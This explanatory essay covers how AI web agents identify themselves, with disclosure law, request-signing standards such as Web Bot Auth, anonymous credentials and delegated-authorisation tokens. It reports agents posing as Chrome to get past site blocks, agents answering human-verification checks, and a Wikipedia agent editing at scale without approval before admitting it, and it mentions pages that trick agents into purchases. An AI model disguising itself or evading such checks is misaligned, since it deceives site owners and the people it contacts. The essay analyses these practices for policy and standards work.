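An agent that deals with both a server and a person should identify itself to each, because a disclosure to one is no use to the other. If an agent books a room at the guesthouse and then writes to ask about parking, it should identify itself in its web requests so that the server can apply the right rate limit. It should also say that it is an agent at the start of its message, because the owner who answers will never see the web requests.

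### What agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents, mostly from their public documentation. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Only seven had published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a site could check. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, and Browser Use advertised browsing "like a human". Some agents may disclose more than their developers document, and some may have changed since 2025.

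The best-known accusation of disguise concerns Perplexity. In August 2025, Corral and colleagues at Cloudflare investigated complaints from customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared clients and still found their content in its answers. The team registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared clients. When the team asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their content in detail.

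Cloudflare reported that after a site blocked Perplexity, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared client.

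A Perplexity spokesperson called the report a "sales pitch", said its screenshots showed that "no content was accessed", and said the bot wasn't Perplexity's, according to CyberScoop. Perplexity later said Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes the company as saying it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

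If that is right, Cloudflare overstated the traffic roughly a hundredfold. But the reply about volume doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe pages on sites that had blocked it by name. A few thousand requests through BrowserBase would be enough, and the sites might have mistaken them for visits from a person. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the requests were Perplexity's, because the requests didn't include its name.

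Perplexity argues that users prompt its fetches. That may be a good reason to ignore robots.txt, but an operator that accepts the argument can still fetch the page under its own name and defend the practice openly.

### Why agents and sites should both disclose

Pattison and colleagues propose a transparency principle under which agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and sites should disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why.

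An agent's duty to identify itself follows from the delegation principle, which covers only agents that a user of the site has authorised. The site may keep out scrapers that no user has authorised, but it can't always tell them from authorised agents. An agent that opens a paywalled article with a valid password but doesn't identify itself looks just like a malicious bot. A site can't be expected to honour a permission it can't check, so an agent that relies on its user's permission should show that it has that permission.

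The weak point in the case for identification is the assumption that it will separate good agents from bad ones. A scraper can claim to be a shopper's agent, so the claim needs proof, perhaps cryptographic. Even proof that someone authorised the software may not help much, because a company that copies its rivals' prices every night has also authorised its software. That software differs from a shopper's agent mostly in how it behaves.

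An agent that identifies itself gives the site someone to complain to and lets the site restrict one operator without restricting the rest. This is a good reason for the agent to disclose that it is automated and who operates it, but a weaker reason to name its user. The site already knows who the user is if she is logged in, and seldom needs to know if she isn't.

Pattison and colleagues are less clear about purpose. In their conclusion they ask agents to disclose it, but in their detailed discussion they treat purpose as part of the agent's duty to stay within what the user authorised. A general description seems enough. The airline can reasonably want to know whether an agent is comparing fares or collecting training data. It doesn't need to know that the traveller has to be in Lisbon for a funeral on May 12, which would reveal that she will pay almost anything.

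A site that blocks a user's agent should say so, because she needs to know this to choose which agent and which sites to use. If it doesn't, she may blame the agent and switch to another, or stay with a site she would otherwise leave. Sites often don't disclose these blocks. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) found that 88% of refusals of user-triggered fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow the fetcher. Of the sites that did disallow such a fetcher, 62% served it the page anyway.

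*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites publish a file called agents.txt with separate rules for personal agents, subscribers' agents and training crawlers. Agents would state their intent in each request so the server could apply the matching rule. The file would make a site's policy much easier to read, but it couldn't by itself stop a training crawler from claiming a personal purpose.

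### When honesty costs access

An agent that identifies itself may lose access that a disguised one keeps. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray requested the same pages from 4,705 of the most popular sites, using the same software and connection but different user-agent strings. When the string was ChatGPT-User, 74% of sites returned the same page as they did for Chrome, 5% returned a different page and 21% refused the request. Refusals of AI fetchers were less common among less popular sites, at between 8% and 11%.

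Only 5.7% of the popular sites refused an invented research bot that belonged to no known company. Many sites were evidently reacting to a familiar name rather than to automation itself. The gap was especially wide on sites behind Cloudflare, where 27% refused ChatGPT-User and 0.9% refused the invented bot. In a related test, 61% to 69% of the refusals a client received under AI names disappeared when it called itself Chrome.

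These figures overstate how often sites refuse an established operator, because the researchers used other operators' names. A site that refuses a false "ChatGPT-User" may be trying to stop impostors. To test this, the researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses the company publishes, to request 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of it. The real fetcher received 77% of the pages. Sites blocked only 2%, and the fetcher itself rejected another 14% of the requests, for example because of robots.txt.

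So Anthropic loses fairly little by identifying its agents honestly. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home loses much more, because she has no published addresses that would prove the agent's name, and it can look like an impostor even when it tells the truth. That is a strong argument for giving small operators a cheap way to prove who they are.

It's a weaker argument for disguise. A site that can't recognise agents can't make exceptions for good ones, and it may respond with stricter checks that also inconvenience people. If the airline refuses an agent that has identified itself, the agent should report the refusal to the traveller, who can open the page in her own browser. It shouldn't tell her the page doesn't exist, or answer from the block page as if it were the real one.

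### Whether a named agent pays more

A site that recognises agents could also charge them more. It might guess that people who use an expensive agent have money, or that someone who has delegated a purchase won't notice an extra £10. It could instead lower its prices, because agents compare shops more thoroughly than people do. The more an agent reveals about its user and her purpose, the easier it is for the site to set a price for her alone.

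Chen, Chen and Karray offer a little reassurance. They found that 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered pages for AI names, but 2.9% did so for the invented bot, so little of the difference was specific to AI. However, they compared passages of text, and warn that this can miss a changed price. They also skipped shopping carts and pages behind logins, where a shop might be most likely to vary a price.

The study found one major news publisher that served AI clients a page containing a bank's sponsored copy, which it did not serve to people or Google's crawler. An agent's user would have had no reason to suspect this. Before a large purchase, the traveller can open the page herself and compare the price with the one her agent was given. Operators could also compare prices across many users' visits and publish the names of sites that charge agents more. An agent protects her better by withholding her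 name and her reasons than by hiding that it is an agent, because a site can still vary its price for any visitor that appears to use Chrome.

### Authorised but unnamed

Anyone may read the magazine's free guide without giving a name, so a user would lose privacy if her agent had to name her there. The loss would matter more to someone reading about a medical condition or a divorce than to a traveller reading about cabin bags. Pattison and colleagues answer that on such pages an agent could by default identify itself "as authorized" without saying who authorised it.

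This is a sensible compromise, but it only partly protects the user's privacy. The operator still knows who the user is and what she read, so she is anonymous only to the site. If the proof of authorisation contains the same code on every visit, sites can link her visits and build a profile without knowing her name. And if she runs her own agent, she is the operator, so naming the operator tells the site who she is.

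Anonymity also has a disadvantage for the site, because if an agent floods the guesthouse with requests, the owner can't tell whom it was working for. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running agent, which could solve this problem. If the operator issues a new identifier for every task, the guesthouse can report or block the agent that misbehaved without learning who its user is, and the magazine can't track the user from one week to the next. The operator can keep a private record of which user each identifier belonged to for a limited time, in case of a serious complaint.

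An agent visiting a free page should say that it is automated and who operates it, but not identify its user. People who run their own agents should be able to use a pseudonym with a working contact address. An agent should reveal its user's identity only when the user would have to reveal it herself, such as to log in or buy a ticket.

### Silence and deception

An agent doesn't deceive anyone merely by not volunteering a fact that nobody has asked for. It deceives if it makes a false statement, or if its operator arranges appearances so that someone will believe something false.

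Suppose the traveller's agent works inside her own copy of Chrome, which sends Chrome's ordinary user-agent string. The string is accurate, because the browser is Chrome. The agent shares her session because, as Educated Guesswork explains, an agent that carries out transactions for a user has to do them as that user. User-agent strings have never been very literal. Even Perplexity's declared fetcher sends one that begins with "Mozilla/5.0", the name of a different company's browser, but people in the trade know the convention and aren't misled.

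An agent that uses Chrome and sends its ordinary user-agent string is therefore only failing to disclose that it is an agent, at least at first. This becomes harder to defend once a site has asked agents to identify themselves, as Amazon did, and the operator keeps the string so that the site can't enforce its rule. An operator that fetches pages from its servers without Chrome, as xAI's service appears to, but still sends Chrome's string is making a false statement from the start. Switching to that string after a block is worse still, because the site has already refused access.

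A box marked "I am not a robot" leaves less room for argument. *IDs for AI Systems* describes human-verification checks as a way to reduce abuse by confirming that a person is performing an action. If the agent ticks the box, the answer is false even if the agent is only the traveller's tool, because the check is for a person who is there now, not for one who wants the ticket.

The agent should stop and let the user complete the check. If the site uses the check only to keep password thieves out of its login page, her completing it may be enough, and the agent can reasonably carry on afterwards. If the check protects scarce concert tickets from automated buying, she should make the purchase herself, since ticking the box and handing control back to the agent would defeat the check's purpose. Some checks run in the background and require no answer. An agent isn't lying when it encounters one,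 but its operator shouldn't disguise it to get through. Sites could make it easier for agents to be honest by adding an option such as "I am an agent acting for a customer", which would lead to a slower queue or a confirmation by the user.

Now suppose the agent writes to the guesthouse owner and signs with the traveller's name. If the agent only drafted the message and the traveller read and sent it, the message is hers, as a dictated letter would be. If the agent sends the message and handles the replies alone, the owner believes she is getting to know a guest. Because of that belief, she may hold a room on trust or spend half an hour recommending restaurants. Even if every sentence in the messages is true, the signature and the friendly first person mislead her about who is writing.

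A short opening would fix this: "I'm an AI assistant writing for Ms Silva, who will confirm any booking herself." It also tells the owner who can make a decision, which is useful if the agent misreads her answer. If she asks whether she is talking to a person, the agent must tell her the truth, even if its user would prefer otherwise.

### The agent that edited Wikipedia

In March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. Soon afterwards the account disclosed that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude with OpenClaw, and added a notice to its user page. An editor silenced it with a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account.

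Wikipedia requires approval before a bot edits on its own at scale, and the agent admitted that it hadn't applied, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. Its disclosure wasn't the stated reason for the block, so the case doesn't prove that honesty puts an agent at a disadvantage. The disclosure also came too late, after volunteers had spent time checking the agent's work. On March 19 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, and they blocked it after it disclosed nothing, hid behind home internet addresses and ignored warnings.

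TomWikiAssist also disclosed too much. When an editor asked about its purpose, it volunteered the full name of the person it said was running it. This may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing editors' identities, and the editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct. An approved bot with a contact address would have given them someone to write to without revealing anyone's identity.

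Pattison and colleagues accept the ban because they think sites should be allowed to restrict agents that cause demonstrated harm and to keep some spaces for people. The harm here was mainly to volunteers, who have limited time to review articles, while software can produce any number of them.

### What the law requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to interact with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the aim is also to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable under the section.

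California's bot law hardly applies to an agent that looks up fares. The statute's "person" includes companies, so an airline could argue that the agent is interacting with it, but an agent that reads a page isn't deceiving the airline about the content of any message. The law also defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated, according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), so an account that the traveller also uses herself may not qualify. The law could apply if an agent with its own account posed as a guest and invented a rival offer to make the guesthouse owner lower her price. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, stalled in committee in August 2025, and the original rule still applies in December 2026.

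The EU's rule is broader because it doesn't depend on an intention to deceive. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which for an agent is usually the operator. The traveller has no duty under Article 50(1).

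The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray, the EU has postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI but left Article 50 largely unchanged. A grace period that ended on December 2 covered only the marking of AI-generated content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

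The Commission names AI agents among the systems covered, but excludes communication between machines. An agent that only loads the airline's pages therefore has no duty under Article 50(1) to tell the server what it is. The exclusion doesn't cover messages to a person. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines extended the duty to third parties an agent meets while carrying out a task. If a provider couldn't reliably rule out such contact, the agent had to be able to disclose that it was an AI. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

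The interaction also has to be direct, so a message that the traveller reads and sends herself probably falls outside the rule. The rule applies if her agent opens the airline's support chat on its own and an employee answers, but not if a chatbot answers. The agent often can't tell which it has reached, and a chatbot may pass the conversation to an employee, so the operator should have the agent say that it is an agent in its first message and again whenever someone new joins.

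## How an agent's operator can be verified: signed requests

A site that asks agents to name their operators needs a way to check the names. Chen and colleagues, who studied how sites treat AI clients, could pose as ChatGPT-User just by putting that name in a header. They call verifiable identity the next problem for a web that agents use.

### Why names and addresses aren't proof

A user-agent string is easy to copy, and sites also use it to identify the visitor's browser. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on Chromium may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, even if its operator wants sites to recognise the agent.

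Some operators also publish the network addresses their agents use. These are harder to fake, since an impostor who sends a false address won't receive the reply. But most operators rent their servers, so the addresses belong to a cloud company and may later pass to another customer. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may come with a previous owner's bad reputation. An address list also doesn't help identify an agent that runs on the traveller's laptop.

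An operator could instead agree on a password with each site. That works for a few partners, but an agent may visit thousands of sites it has never dealt with.

Public-key signatures don't require a shared secret. The operator's software generates a pair of long numbers, a private key that the operator keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The software computes a signature, a short string of characters, from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but can't feasibly work out the private key or sign anything new. If even one character of the message changes, the check fails.

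### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for signing agents' requests. It builds on RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing chosen parts of a web message. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and their draft works roughly like this:

1. The operator publishes its public keys in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed "well-known" address on its domain.
2. The agent lists the parts of the request it wants to protect and signs them. It adds the signature to the request, along with the list and the operator's address.
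3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the key directory from that address and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The site checks the signature against the public key and makes sure it hasn't expired. It may also check a nonce, a random value that should never appear twice.

Suppose the traveller's agent runs on its operator's servers and opens an airline's page of Lisbon fares. Its request might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

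```http
GET /fares/lisbon HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796428800; expires=1796429100;
                 keyid="poqk..."; nonce="n9p4..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNF...:
```

| Part | What it establishes | Attack it stops |
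|---|---|---|
| `@method`, `@path` | The request is to read this page | Reusing the signature for something else, such as a cancellation |
| `@authority` | The request is for this airline | Reusing the signature at another site |
| `signature-agent` | The signature covers the operator's address | Putting a different operator's address on the request |
| `created`, `expires` | The signature lasts five minutes | Reusing a captured request next week |
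| `nonce` | The value belongs to this request alone | Reusing the request within the five minutes |
| `keyid` | Which of the operator's keys to check | Signing with a key the operator has withdrawn |
| `tag` | The signature is for Web Bot Auth | Passing off a signature meant for another purpose |
| `Signature` | The holder of the private key signed all this | Forging the request or altering the parts above |

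The draft doesn't require all of this protection. An agent can comply by signing only the site's name and the operator's address, with an expiry time. Anyone who obtained that signature, perhaps from a leaked log, could then attach it to any request to the same airline until it expired. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, which is a long time for a stolen signature to work. The nonce is also optional, and it helps only if the airline keeps a record of the nonces it has received.

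Even the fuller example leaves parts of a request unsigned. `@path` omits anything after a question mark in the address, where fare searches often put their dates. The signature doesn't cover the contents of a form either, so someone who could alter a booking in transit could change the passenger's name without invalidating the signature. Agents can cover both by signing the full address and a digest, or fingerprint, of the form. An operator whose agents make purchases should sign both and let its signatures expire within minutes.

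At a meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish someone else's public key at their own address, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. To prevent misuse of this, under the current draft the signature covers the operator's address, and sites are meant to look up the address and key together.

A check can also be inconclusive, for instance because the operator's key directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request as unverified, not invalid, and to fall back on their usual checks. They offer no quick remedy for a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites will accept it until their copies of the directory expire. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

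### A card that describes the agent

A signature ties a request to an address but doesn't show what the agent is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a companion file called a Signature Agent Card, in which an operator can list the agent's name, a contact address, the robots.txt instructions the agent follows, and its expected rate of requests. In the sample card, the expected rate is an average of ten requests a second, with a maximum of 100.

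The card's "trigger" field distinguishes a "fetcher", which acts when a user asks, from a "crawler", which scans by itself. Operators rely on this distinction when they exempt user-triggered fetches from robots.txt. The card also has a purpose field, which should draw on a standard list such as the AI Preferences vocabulary, though that vocabulary may have no good term for comparing fares for one person.

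The comparison site could use the card to set one limit for all of an operator's agents and to find a contact if they exceed it. But nearly every field is optional, and the format for request rates isn't settled yet. The draft also describes registries, which are lists of cards that anyone can publish, for example on a file server. It doesn't set a standard of conduct for being listed.

### Passing trust through intermediaries

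Often one company's agent runs on another company's servers, and a site it visits may recognise only the second company. Lee and Becker give the example of a site that trusts the payments company Stripe but not everyone who has built Stripe's tools into a weekend project.

One proposal is to use an existing header, Forwarded, which lets intermediaries pass on information that would otherwise get lost. A hosting platform could add `Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"` to say that it is relaying a request for OpenAI, which will use the page only for indexing, excerpts and links. A site that allows OpenAI could then admit the request even if it came through several intermediaries.

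This works only if the site trusts each intermediary to report accurately. The platform's signature could prove that it wrote the header, but not that OpenAI was its customer. Meunier and Major describe a stronger arrangement for an agent that uses a remote browser. The agent signs the request, and then the browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can check both signatures itself, but they don't prove that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

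These methods identify companies but not individual users, which matters when 200 people share one agent and one of them abuses a site. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem as servers being able to observe the intermediary but no longer the person behind it. Sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent by using a "Hashed User ID", according to Rijo (2026) in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. A hash is a code computed from data that is hard to reverse, so a site could slow down one account without learning whose it is or affecting the other 199 people. The code would have to differ from site to site, or sites could link a user's visits.

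### What a valid signature doesn't show

Suppose a company that copies airlines' prices registers the domain friendly-fares.example, publishes a key there and signs every request correctly. An airline can verify each signature, but this proves only that the sender controls a key published at that domain. The airline still doesn't know who owns the domain or whether the agent will behave well. A signature from a famous domain such as openai.com identifies the operator mainly because the airline already knows who owns the domain.

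The company could also state in a signed header that it is comparing fares for a customer. Chowdhury notes that a signature on a stated purpose proves who stated it, but not that it is true. The signature also doesn't show that a user authorised the request, which needs separate proof. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that an AI model is involved either, because an ordinary script can use an agent's signing key.

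A signature lets the airline recognise the same visitor next time. If friendly-fares.example overloads the site on Monday, the airline can block it on Tuesday without affecting other agents. But the company can then buy a new domain for a few pounds and start again, and the draft includes nothing to prevent this. Signatures are therefore much better for admitting agents a site already trusts than for keeping out those it doesn't.

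### From first drafts to a working group

Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025. Interest was strong at a session in Madrid that July, but some participants worried about the work's scope and whether it was achievable. The organisers revised the plan, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved a working group on October 23.

Less than two weeks later, in Montréal, several participants objected that the group was choosing a solution before it had agreed on the problem. The chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss the purpose of the work, and one chair, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun".

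According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group set itself a deadline of April 2026 to submit one standard for authenticating bots and another for describing them, and a deadline of August for operational advice. It missed the April deadline for authentication. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on September 1, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and hadn't yet submitted it for approval. The card was still an individual proposal in June, and the charter page lists no document for the August milestone.

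Adoption means the group has agreed to work from this draft, so the details can still change. In November, a new coalition set out to bring agent identity to the IETF, though Rijo notes that the coalition's members are unnamed.

### Who signs and who checks

Few agents sign their requests. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did. Meta began signing some requests from its shopping assistant Muse around October 12, 2026, without announcing it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change but found that few of the requests were signed. Amazon had blocked Muse the month before. Signatures could help Amazon distinguish Muse from imitations, but Amazon could still block it.

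Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites behind it and has a programme for "signed agents". A guide on a personal blog, *web-bot-auth*, adds that the hosting companies AWS and Vercel also check them, and that Google is experimenting with signing for Google-Agent.

Because so few agents sign their requests, a site would be unwise to treat a missing signature as a sign of bad intent. Meunier and Major write that its absence reveals nothing about the sender, who may well be a person using an ordinary browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) gives organisations stricter advice on agents that ask to do something consequential: "No signature, no entry." But an agent in a customer's own browser may look just like the customer, so Loosemore also recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation, which work whether or not the site has detected the agent.

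### Power for those who keep the lists

A bad operator can easily change its domain, so sites have good reason to admit only agents on an approved list. Critics in Montréal expected this to favour large companies. Daniel Gillmor thought the overall effect might be a fast lane for well-resourced providers. Mark Nottingham, who had presented the original case for the work, acknowledged a risk of centralisation as established bots build up reputations.

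Defenders can reply that Web Bot Auth needs no central list. Any site can fetch an operator's keys and make its own decision, and under its charter the group is supposed to avoid architectural bottlenecks. Checking is also fast. Chowdhury's system, which verifies signatures and enforces a site's terms, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request on a single virtual processor.

This reply is right about the technology, but judging thousands of unfamiliar domains takes much more work than checking their signatures, so the guesthouse owner will probably leave it to a company like Cloudflare. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across the sites behind Cloudflare "a deterrent with teeth". It should deter misconduct, but it would hurt an honest operator just as much if Cloudflare misjudged them. Cloudflare also isn't neutral, since it sells bot-blocking tools. Published criteria, a right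 of appeal and competing lists would all reduce the danger.

John Levine compared the problem to email, where systems for judging senders are still imperfect after three decades of development. Anyone can run a mail server, but the large providers' filters largely determine whether its messages arrive. Agents could face a similar situation.

### Small operators and agents at home

A small developer can publish a key much more easily than she can buy a block of addresses. The draft lets her put the key file on a page of someone else's website, so she doesn't need her own domain, but the sites she visits then can't assume that the website's owner vouches for her. Brian Campbell suggested that exchanging certificates when a connection opens would add less overhead than signing every request. With either method, she could prove that she is the same visitor as last week, but she would start with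 no reputation. Alissa Cooper argued that commercial companies will be fine and that the group should focus on independent good actors with fewer resources.

Signing is hardest for an agent that works in the user's own browser. If the operator put its private key on the user's laptop, the user or a thief could copy it and sign anything in the operator's name. The operator could keep the key on its servers and sign each request from there, but this would add a delay and show the operator every address the agent visits. If each laptop had its own key, websites could use it to identify the user wherever the agent went. An open-source project can't keep a key secret if it includes the key in its public software.

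The browser might eventually provide the proof. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, June 2026) reports that browser makers and Cloudflare are developing a protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents.

### The loss of anonymity

Eric Rescorla objected in Montréal that the internet is for users and that anonymous browsing is worth protecting. He wanted the group to protect sites from heavy traffic without helping them discriminate between bots. Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that checks what prices a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a better price or turn it away. Samuel Schlesinger found the example very compelling.

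Meunier and Major answer that signing is voluntary, and that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself shouldn't use the protocol. They also advise against tying a key to an individual. But their draft lets a site refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. If many sites do that, agents will in practice have to sign.

Signing requests reduces privacy only slightly for a large operator's users, since thousands of them share its signature. Someone who runs her own agent may lose more privacy because she may be the only one using her key.

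### Proving good standing anonymously

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose that a site should learn only that an agent belongs to an approved group. Suppose the traveller runs her own agent and sends it to the comparison site:

1. She registers the agent with an "anchor", an organisation that vets applicants under a published policy. It might require proof that they are a registered company, or a payment of $100. The anchor gives her agent a signed endorsement.
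2. On its first visit, the agent proves to the site that it holds a valid endorsement from this anchor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the site doesn't learn whose endorsement it is.
3. The proof contains a code specific to that endorsement, that site and the current period. If the agent tries to register twice in the same period, the code repeats and the site can refuse.
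4. The site, or a service working with it, issues a credential for a limited number of requests. The agent can use these without the site being able to link them to one another.

If the site allowed 200 requests a day per endorsement, the traveller's 124 searches would fit within one. A company that wanted 6,000 fares a day would need 30 endorsements, which would cost $3,000 at $100 each. If endorsements were free, the limit would hardly slow the company. But a fee high enough to deter the company would also deter someone who wants a cheap flight, so anchors would need another way to stop people from registering many times.

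The site also gives up some control. It can cap each agent's requests, but it can't single out a misbehaving agent, keep a record of each agent's conduct, or match an agent to a name in robots.txt. Even the anchor can't tell which agent used an endorsement. Rescorla and Barnes accept these limits because a site that could recognise a bad agent could also discriminate against a good one. A network address may still identify the agent, and an anchor with only five customers provides little anonymity.

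Anchors would also hold some of the power that critics fear from approved lists, because an agent that no accepted anchor will endorse can't prove anything. Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the organisations that issue security certificates to websites, which have several to choose from. Their proposal is at an early stage and hasn't had much security analysis, but the working group set aside 40 minutes for it at its July 2026 meeting, the same as for signed requests, according to the IETF (2026) agenda.

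A site could accept both signed requests and anonymous credentials. A large operator should sign its requests, because its users lose little privacy and sites get someone to hold responsible. An anonymous credential would be better for a traveller with her own agent while she compares fares.

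## How a user's authorisation can be verified, and who answers for the agent

When the traveller has chosen a fare, the airline needs to know which company runs her agent, that she sent the agent, and that she allowed it to buy this ticket. If the agent buys the wrong ticket, who pays may depend on what the airline could check at the time.

### What a shared password gives away

The easiest way to authorise an agent is to give it a password or let it work in a logged-in browser. Suppose the traveller does this and tells the agent to spend no more than £150. The airline never learns of the limit. Her login also lets the agent cancel her other bookings, spend her air miles and read her passport number, and she has to trust it not to. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, but that helps only if the agent doesn't have it. To withdraw the agent's access, she has to change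 her password or end the session, which may log her out of her own devices too.

The airline's records also become less useful, because they show only that her account bought a ticket. If the agent bought the wrong one, she can't easily prove that she didn't do it herself, and she can also blame the agent for her own mistakes. Sharing credentials leaves gaps in accountability, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The gaps matter most for payments and health data, which need non-repudiation, meaning evidence that stops someone from later denying what they did.

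NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates it. A company can arrange this for agents on its own systems, but an airline can't do so for the agents its customers choose. NIST expects customers to go on sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### Permission in the form of a token

Websites already have a better way to share access, a widely used authorisation standard called OAuth 2.0. Suppose the traveller wants an online calendar to show her flights. The calendar sends her to the airline's own login page, where she signs in and approves the request, so the calendar never receives her password. The airline then gives the calendar an access token, a string of characters that lets it read her itinerary but not change it. OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth 2.0. A provider such as Google checks who she is and issues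 a signed ID token, which other sites can verify.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending these standards to agents with two more tokens:

1. The traveller signs in to her OpenID provider, which issues the usual ID token for her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider and it gets an agent-ID token, which holds a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what the agent can't do. The operator could handle this step in the background.
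3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to both of the others and lists what the agent may do for her.

A simplified delegation token for the Lisbon flight might look like this:

```json
{
  "user_token":  "sha256:7c1e...",
  "agent_token": "sha256:e90b...",
  "site": "airline.example",
  "allowed": {"book": {"tickets": 1, "to": "LIS", "max_gbp": 150,
                       "depart": ["2027-05-01", "2027-05-31"]}},
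  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z",
  "check_revoked": "https://id.example/revoked",
  "signature": "b41f..."
}
```

The codes in the first two lines are fingerprints of the other tokens, so nobody can attach this permission to a different user or agent. Her signature prevents the operator from raising the limit to £400. The airline can enforce the limit itself, even if a malicious page has tricked the agent into trying to buy something more expensive.

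Ordinary software can check all the limits in the example, but it can't check an instruction like "Find me a good flight". South and colleagues think plain-language instructions are too ambiguous, and too easy to attack, to serve as the only control. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules for her to approve. She could overlook a mistake, especially in a long list of rules, but a wrong date in a short list is fairly easy to spot.

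The token in the example expires at six in the evening. NIST warns against long-lived tokens because anyone who gets hold of the common "bearer" kind can use it. A method called DPoP reduces this danger by making the client prove with each request that it also holds a private key. Revocation is harder because, if the traveller changes her mind at five, she depends on the airline to check the revocation address before it sells the ticket.

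The scheme is also more work for her than sharing a password. South and colleagues compare it to setting up a new email program, where people have to sign in to one service after another. And the airline has to support the scheme. A browser agent clicks through pages built for people, and those pages rely on a login cookie.

### The state of the standards

Several organisations are trying to fill the gaps. DeCock, who follows OAuth standards for the identity software company Duende, cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the IETF's OAuth group in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026). One of the more advanced drafts, on identity chaining, was approved in the summer of 2026 to become a proposed standard. It lets a permission carry over from one organisation to another. For example, if a travel agency's agent needs something from an airline, the agency's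 authorisation server vouches for the original request, and the airline's server then issues its own token.

A much earlier draft deals with purchases that need a person's approval. Currently, an agent may ask "Shall I buy this?" in its own chat window, where the airline can't see whether anyone answered. Under the draft, the airline would respond to an attempted purchase with a signed description of it. The agent would pass this to the traveller's authorisation server, and couldn't alter it without invalidating the signature. The server would get her approval and issue a token for that purchase alone, which the agent would present when it tried again. This would give shops that want a person to confirm each order a way to check that someone did.

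Asking the user to approve every action would be a mistake. NIST points to attackers who send people repeated login prompts until someone taps "allow", and expects that agents that ask too often will also teach their users to approve requests without checking them. An airline should probably ask the user to confirm a £400 ticket, but not the choice of an aisle seat.

In June 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, adopted a draft on what should happen when a system can't allow an action until someone meets a condition, such as giving consent (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

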